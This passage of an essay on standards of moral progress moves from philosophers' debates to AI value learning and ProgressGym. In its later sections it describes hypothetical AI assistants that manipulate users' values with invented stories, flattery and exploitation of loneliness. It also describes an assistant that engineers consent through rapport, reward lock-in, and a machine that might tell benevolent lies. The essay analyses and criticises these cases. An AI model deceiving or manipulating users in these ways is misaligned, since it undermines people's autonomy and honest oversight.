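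Wealth might also explain why people became more liberal. Huemer objects that aristocrats were rich and secure for centuries without becoming liberal. But *Testing Moral Progress* gives several examples of differences that appear between rich and poor societies but not between rich and poor people in the same society. For instance, rich countries have much lower birth rates than poor ones, even where rich and poor families in the same country have about the same number of children. The aristocrats lived in poor societies, so their example doesn't rule wealth out.

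Suppose convergence had an 80% chance of happening if people can detect moral truth and a 40% chance if they can't. Observing convergence would then double the odds that they can. But if Cofnas is right that self-interest and empathy would have produced convergence anyway, the second figure might also be 80%, and observing convergence would leave the odds unchanged. That would remove one argument for realism but, as Cofnas accepts, wouldn't disprove it. *Moral Teleology*, by the philosopher Hanno Sauer, goes further and argues that realism can't account for moral progress at all, while cultural evolution can explain where many welcome changes came from.

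The truth standard could be correct even if Huemer's argument fails, because it concerns what progress *is*, not how people can detect it. Its main difficulty is that nobody can directly compare a society's values with the moral facts. Huemer replies that liberal beliefs deserve extra trust because they go against the biases we would expect culture and genes to produce, such as the idea that one's own group is superior. A judge who rules against her brother is more credible for the same reason. But if Cofnas is right, equality is in most people's interest, so believing in it goes against their biases less than Huemer suggests.

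### A wider circle

It is easier to check whether a society gives moral standing to beings it used to ignore. Buchanan and Powell's *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) concentrates on this kind of progress, which it calls inclusive, but treats it as one important form among others.

Buchanan and Powell's theory also addresses when such gains last. *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (2016) argues that people are born able to develop either an inclusive or an exclusive morality, depending partly on whether they detect signs of threat from outsiders while growing up. For early humans, strangers might bring disease or compete for scarce food, but they might also offer trade or marriage. Where life is harsh and strangers seem dangerous, people learn to care only about their own group. Buchanan and Powell therefore call inclusive morality a "luxury good", likely to be widespread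 and stable only where people have overcome those conditions.

If this is right, a society could lose its concern for outsiders without anyone refuting the case for it. That concern can weaken if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe they have returned. A politician who falsely tells voters that migrants carry a deadly disease might do as much damage as a real epidemic. In a summary of his later book (2020), Buchanan describes how tribal thinking makes political disputes look like supreme emergencies in which ordinary moral limits no longer apply.

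The theory explains hostility to foreigners better than it explains some other exclusions. Cofnas points out that men oppressed women because they had more power and could ignore what women wanted, not because they saw women as a dangerous outside group. The claim about luxury also seems too strong if it covers moral reasoning itself and not just its widespread success. *Debating Buchanan's Our Moral Fate* (2021) argues that exercising moral reasoning cannot be a luxury good. Many enslaved people argued for universal freedom while living in about the harshest conditions there were. Security may affect whether the majority listens to such arguments more than whether anyone thinks of them.

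Using inclusion as a standard for progress requires a prior view about who deserves to be included. If a country gave rights to chatbots that felt nothing, and cut hospital budgets to honour those rights, it would have widened its moral circle by mistake. Someone who believes that duties arise from family or faith may also think that equal concern for everyone leaves too little for the people to whom one owes most. Anyone who calls a wider circle an improvement has to show that this view is wrong, which requires more than showing that the circle includes more members.

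### Solving problems and learning from them

Philip Kitcher, who wrote *Moral Progress* (2021), rejects what he calls the "Discovery View", on which people make progress by finding moral truths that were there all along. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* sets out his alternative. On this view, our ancestors invented morality as a "social technology" for extending people's limited sympathy for one another, and individuals and societies make progress when they change their moral practices to overcome the problems they face. In the same way, doctors can make progress against tuberculosis without any idea of what a perfectly healthy human being would be like.

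But people disagree about what the problem is. In 1850, slaveholders complained that enslaved people kept escaping to the free states. Congress dealt with the complaint by passing the Fugitive Slave Act, which required officials in those states to help return them. If solving a problem is enough to make a change count as progress, then this law was progress.

Kitcher can exclude it by appealing to his method. According to the book's description, as carried by the bookseller Akademika, he thinks people make progress through discussions that become more inclusive and better informed, in which they engage with each other's perspectives and look for actions everyone can tolerate. No enslaved person would have tolerated the Act. This is a good answer, but it depends largely on the rule that everyone's perspective counts, which slaveholders denied. The method also needs people to speak for animals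 and future generations, who can't take part.

The critical theorist Rahel Jaeggi judges progress by how a society changes, not by a list of improvements. *Trust the Process* (Sauer, 2025) explains that she wants to avoid the colonial habit of treating one culture's values as the goal for all others. She describes progress as a process in which people learn from experience and build on what they have learned. A society progresses when it learns from a crisis and regresses when something blocks that learning. For example, after a famine, one government might investigate its grain policy while another jails the journalists who reported the deaths. An observer can tell that the second government has stopped learning without knowing the ideal grain policy.

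Jaeggi's standard is attractive for judging slow changes because people can apply it before they know where the changes will end. Its weakness is that people also learn to do terrible things. A secret police force may study each failed crackdown and become very good at preventing protest. Jaeggi could reply that the police have learned to suppress a conflict rather than resolve it. But distinguishing suppression from resolution requires deciding whether the protesters' complaint was legitimate, and this seems to require a standard other than learning.

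### What people would want on reflection

Another approach is to ask what people would approve of if they were fully informed and had thought carefully. By this standard, everyone could be wrong now, even if there are no moral facts independent of people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI in 2004 under the name *coherent extrapolated volition*. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this would give him box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should help humanity in a similar way, by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. It would act only where those wishes agreed. If people in 1700 had built such a machine, it would not necessarily have preserved slavery, because it would have acted on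 what they would have thought after much more reflection.

This depends on reflection leading people to roughly the same place. A small model shows how it might not. Let *x* be how much weight someone gives to animals' interests, from 0 for none to 1 for as much as human interests, and suppose that each round of reflection changes it to

$$x_{n+1} = 3x_n^2 - 2x_n^3$$

Each round, people who start above 0.5 find the arguments for animals a little more convincing, and people who start below 0.5 find them a little less convincing. After eight rounds, someone who begins at 0.55 reaches about 0.999 and someone who begins at 0.45 falls to about 0.001, even though both had the same facts and followed the same rule. Both now approve of where they are, and neither has made a mistake by their own standards.

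Nobody knows whether human reflection works like this. But Joe Carlsmith's 2021 essay "On the limits of idealized values" argues that the choice of procedure raises a similar problem even for one person. A procedure for idealising a woman might have her study philosophy for a thousand years or live a hundred different lives, and it might give her a faster brain or let her change her emotions. Different procedures could produce people who disagree with one another and whom she would hardly recognise. If she picks a procedure by asking which one her ideal self would choose, her reasoning is circular. Carlsmith concludes that nothing settles the matter in advance, so at some point she has to decide what to care about rather than discover it.

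Under Yudkowsky's rule of acting only on agreement, a machine would leave alone the questions on which reflection divides people. This limits the damage, but the machine will have little to do if reflection divides people on most important questions. Reflection is most useful as a standard for ruling values out. If someone would reject a value as soon as she learned one plain fact, such as that its main promoter had invented the evidence, most reasonable ways of reflecting will probably lead her to reject it. The conclusions of a long reflection by a whole society could also depend on where it started and which arguments came first.

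### Progress as the winners' story

Amy Allen, another critical theorist, is suspicious of attempts to set standards for progress. In *The End of Progress* (2016), she separates progress as a goal, which people may reasonably pursue, from progress as a supposed fact about how the present grew out of the past. She objects that European philosophers have used the supposed fact to support the goal. They treat modern Europe as the result of a long process of learning, which makes other societies seem to be at an earlier stage of that process.

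Abolition shows how such a story can do harm. In the 1880s, King Leopold II of Belgium presented his plans for the Congo partly as a campaign against the slave trade. After he gained control of the territory, his agents forced its people to collect rubber, taking hostages and killing those who resisted. European governments had good reason to be proud of abolishing slavery, and their pride made it easier for them to believe him.

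Huemer would be a natural target for criticism. He includes the end of empire in his evidence, and thinks the British Empire collapsed because the British had more of a conscience than earlier conquerors. Cofnas emphasises what colonised people did to overthrow the empire.

The winners' story may still be true, since people can use a true claim about the past as an excuse for conquest. Allen also has to explain how she can condemn colonialism if every standard belongs to some particular history. She answers that people can judge from within their own commitments while remaining modest about them, and can recognise progress in particular matters without claiming that their society is ahead overall. Her answer fits well with naming the respect in which things have improved, though it is more a warning about how to use a standard than a replacement for one.

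### The abolition test

Huemer asks why slavery was abolished and answers, "Because slavery was unjust." The other standards support his verdict for different reasons, and under each one a different kind of evidence could count against it.

| Standard | Why abolition was progress | What would count against this |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Slavery was always wrong, and people came to see it | A sound argument that slavery was permissible |
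| Inclusion | People recognised the standing of those they had treated as property | Continued exclusion of the freed people |
| Problem-solving | It removed a terrible burden from the enslaved | Forced labour under another name |
| Learning | Societies faced the conflict over slavery and changed the practice that caused it | Abolition by decree, with no change in how people thought |
| Reflective endorsement | Informed and careful people would approve of it, including former slaveholders | Slaveholders who still favoured slavery after full reflection |
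| Allen's scepticism | By commitments people now hold, it ended a great wrong, though it didn't put Europe ahead of everyone else | Use of the story to justify new domination |

Some of the evidence listed in the last column exists. The convict leasing that the Thirteenth Amendment permitted was forced labour under another name, so the problem-solving verdict must be more qualified than the verdict from truth. A determined slaveholder might also have kept defending slavery however long he reflected. Someone who relies on reflective endorsement could answer that the enslaved people's reflection counts too. But if the two sides reach different conclusions on reflection, the standard alone gives no reason why the enslaved people's should prevail.

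The agreement supports the standards less than it seems to, because philosophers chose them partly for fitting cases like abolition, one of Kitcher's three main examples. Few philosophers would have defended a theory that classed abolition as a decline. The standards may still disagree about cases that philosophers didn't use to choose them.

### Values from persuasive machines

Suppose a company secretly designs its popular AI assistants to turn people against eating meat. The assistants try millions of approaches and keep whatever works. They show some users accurate films of slaughterhouses. They tell others invented stories, flatter them, or raise the subject when they are lonely. In ten years the share of vegetarians rises from 5% to 70%, and most of them sincerely care about animals. Assume also that animals' suffering matters and that people used to give it far too little weight.

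People's values have improved by the standard of truth, since they are closer to the facts, and also by the standard of inclusion. Kitcher's account gives a mixed result, because the change relieves a great deal of suffering but didn't come from the kind of open discussion he recommends. It is hard to call the change progress at all on Jaeggi's account, because nobody learned anything from a crisis and the company may have made it harder for people to learn from the next one. Allen would presumably ask who will write the history of those ten years, and whether the assistants will help to write it.

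Under the standard of reflective endorsement, people can endorse a value and still reject the way they acquired it. If the company revealed everything, many users might be furious about what it did and still decide, after looking at the evidence for themselves, that they were right to give up meat. Others might find that they had cared only because of the invented stories.

Users' consent doesn't settle whether a change is progress either. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, imagines an assistant that must get explicit approval before it takes important actions. Over time it builds an emotional rapport with users, and they approve actions they would otherwise have refused. Their approval fits what the designers meant by consent, but it isn't a free choice.

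An AI system could also interfere with people's values by keeping them the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses the term "reward lock-in" for cases in which an AI system unnaturally keeps one person's preferences fixed during their interaction. If an assistant steered a user away from every film and conversation that might have made him care about animals, there would be no change of values to judge, but he could still object, if he found out, that the assistant had decided for him what he would care about.

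### Does it matter how people came to a good value?

A strict standard that never counted a good value acquired through manipulation as progress would disqualify many historical changes. Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation was partly a measure to win a war, and Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* moved readers by making them cry. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that moral views may converge for reasons unrelated to reasoning, and that a realist therefore needs a further argument to show that people converged for the *right* reasons. This is a serious problem for inferring truth from convergence, but it isn't a reason to regret the convergence.

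The cause of a change in values can be evidence of whether it was an improvement, so the opposite view, that only the result counts, is incomplete. People usually can't check directly whether a new value is better. Suppose that honest public debate leads to the better of two views 70% of the time, while a company that can instil either view picks the better one half the time. Someone who knows only the cause of a change should be 70% confident that it was an improvement if it came from debate, and 50% confident if it came from the company. If she has already established that the new value is better, as in the example of the vegetarians, knowing the cause doesn't make her more confident.

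The cause of a change in values also affects whether the change lasts. People who know why they hold a value can defend it and apply it to new cases. A man who stopped eating meat because an assistant flattered him may start again when a rival company's assistant flatters him more skilfully. If every user's values depend on whoever runs the most persuasive machine, the share could fall from 70% back to 5% within another ten years. Honest persuasion doesn't guarantee against this, but it gives people reasons they can draw on when someone tries to change their minds.

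Parents can't avoid shaping their children's values, and hardly anyone discounts a child's dislike of cruelty for that reason. The important difference seems to be whether people can later examine the value and give it up if they find it mistaken. A good upbringing leaves them able to do this. The assistants could have left users able to do it too, if they had used only the accurate films and told users who had sent the films.

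In the example, conduct seems to have improved, because far fewer animals suffer, and people's beliefs seem closer to the truth. But people don't seem to have become better at moral judgment. They may have become worse at it, and the company has also wronged them. Someone who cares mostly about animals may think the result was worth this, but the next company to do this might have a worse cause.

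### Training AI on moral change

Companies commonly train AI systems on people's current preferences, including mistaken ones. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by having AI learn from how values changed in the past.

ProgressGym uses 18 language models trained on texts written between 1221 and 2022, a smaller and a larger one for each century, as stand-ins for people of the time. It measures each model's values by scoring its answers to 5,104 questions, many of them about moral dilemmas, on 19 dimensions. It then sets three tasks for an AI system that moves through the centuries: keeping up with the stand-ins' changing values, predicting later ones, and interacting with stand-ins whose values the system is influencing.

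The team compared methods that retrain the system on each century's preferences with methods that project past trends forward. The results depended on the training technique. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system to earn high scores from a model of people's preferences, the best projecting method beat the best retraining method at anticipating later values, by 29.5 to 23.3. With a more direct technique that doesn't use such a model, retraining was slightly ahead, by 31.7 to 31.3, but projection did better in the task where influence ran both ways, by 39.0 to 36.7. Two of the projecting methods damaged the system so badly in that task that it could no longer follow instructions well enough to be tested. The team calls this work exploratory.

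The greater difficulty is what the scores mean. In the last two tasks, the measure of progress is

$$U = \sum_{n}\sum_{m}\max_{k\ge m}\,\langle \phi(\hat{s}_k), \phi(\theta_n)\rangle$$

The term in angle brackets measures how closely the values at step *n* resemble those of century *k*. The values at step *n* are the AI system's in the second task and the stand-in's in the third. For each starting century *m*, the formula takes the best match among that century and all later ones, so values that resemble a later century can score higher. For example, values identical to the thirteenth century's would match perfectly only when *m* is the thirteenth century, while values identical to the twenty-first century's would match perfectly for all nine values of *m*.

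Qiu and colleagues call this value-neutral because they don't assume a direction for progress, but they do assume that later is better, which the model of randomly flipping values puts in doubt. A researcher in 1700 who applied the same formula to the texts of the previous nine centuries would have counted growing acceptance of plantation slavery as progress. Allen's objection also applies, since the texts are overwhelmingly in English. The team acknowledges the lack of cultural diversity and reports that the stand-ins had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. *ProgressGym* is therefore better evidence that one can build such tests than that any method passes them.

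More recent proposals do not depend on predicting how values will change. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, point out that people say they want accurate and honest AI but tend to reward answers that agree with them. They would train AI to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let it adapt to local values only where those limits allow. They prefer this to coherent extrapolated volition because a machine following that approach might tell benevolent lies if it concluded that idealised humans would approve of them. Their system would not lie even to produce a good result. It would have ruled out the assistants' invented stories about animals, though perhaps not the flattery or the timing.

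Abolition is a harder test for Kazeev and Phan's position. An AI assistant in Ohio in 1851 could have refused to help a slave catcher, since they don't require AI to carry out every lawful request. It is much less clear whether it could have helped a fugitive reach Canada. They say that lawfulness means predictable and impersonal rules, not obedience to every statute, and that most lawbreaking is self-interested. Both points are reasonable, but neither settles what the assistant should do when the law is predictable and monstrous. Their paper is an argument and contains no experiment.

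Spizzirri argues that any specification of values becomes a trap once it stops changing in response to the process it governs, partly because the AI's own effects on the world will change what words such as "consent" mean. This is a strong argument against training a system once and never revising it, but it is less clear what should be allowed to revise it. An assistant that updates its values from users it has already persuaded could get caught in the feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues modelled in their later study of lock-in.

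*Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that AI can take on human moral values from patterns in human writing and from principles that developers build in, and it treats the result as a first version of a digital moral sense. It notes that humans have extended their moral sense from the tribe to all of humanity and to animals. Nobody has shown that an AI system's values would develop the same way. Spizzirri says that whether anyone can build a system whose values develop well is still an empirical question, and he plans a series of six papers, ending with a test on artificial agents that have bodies.
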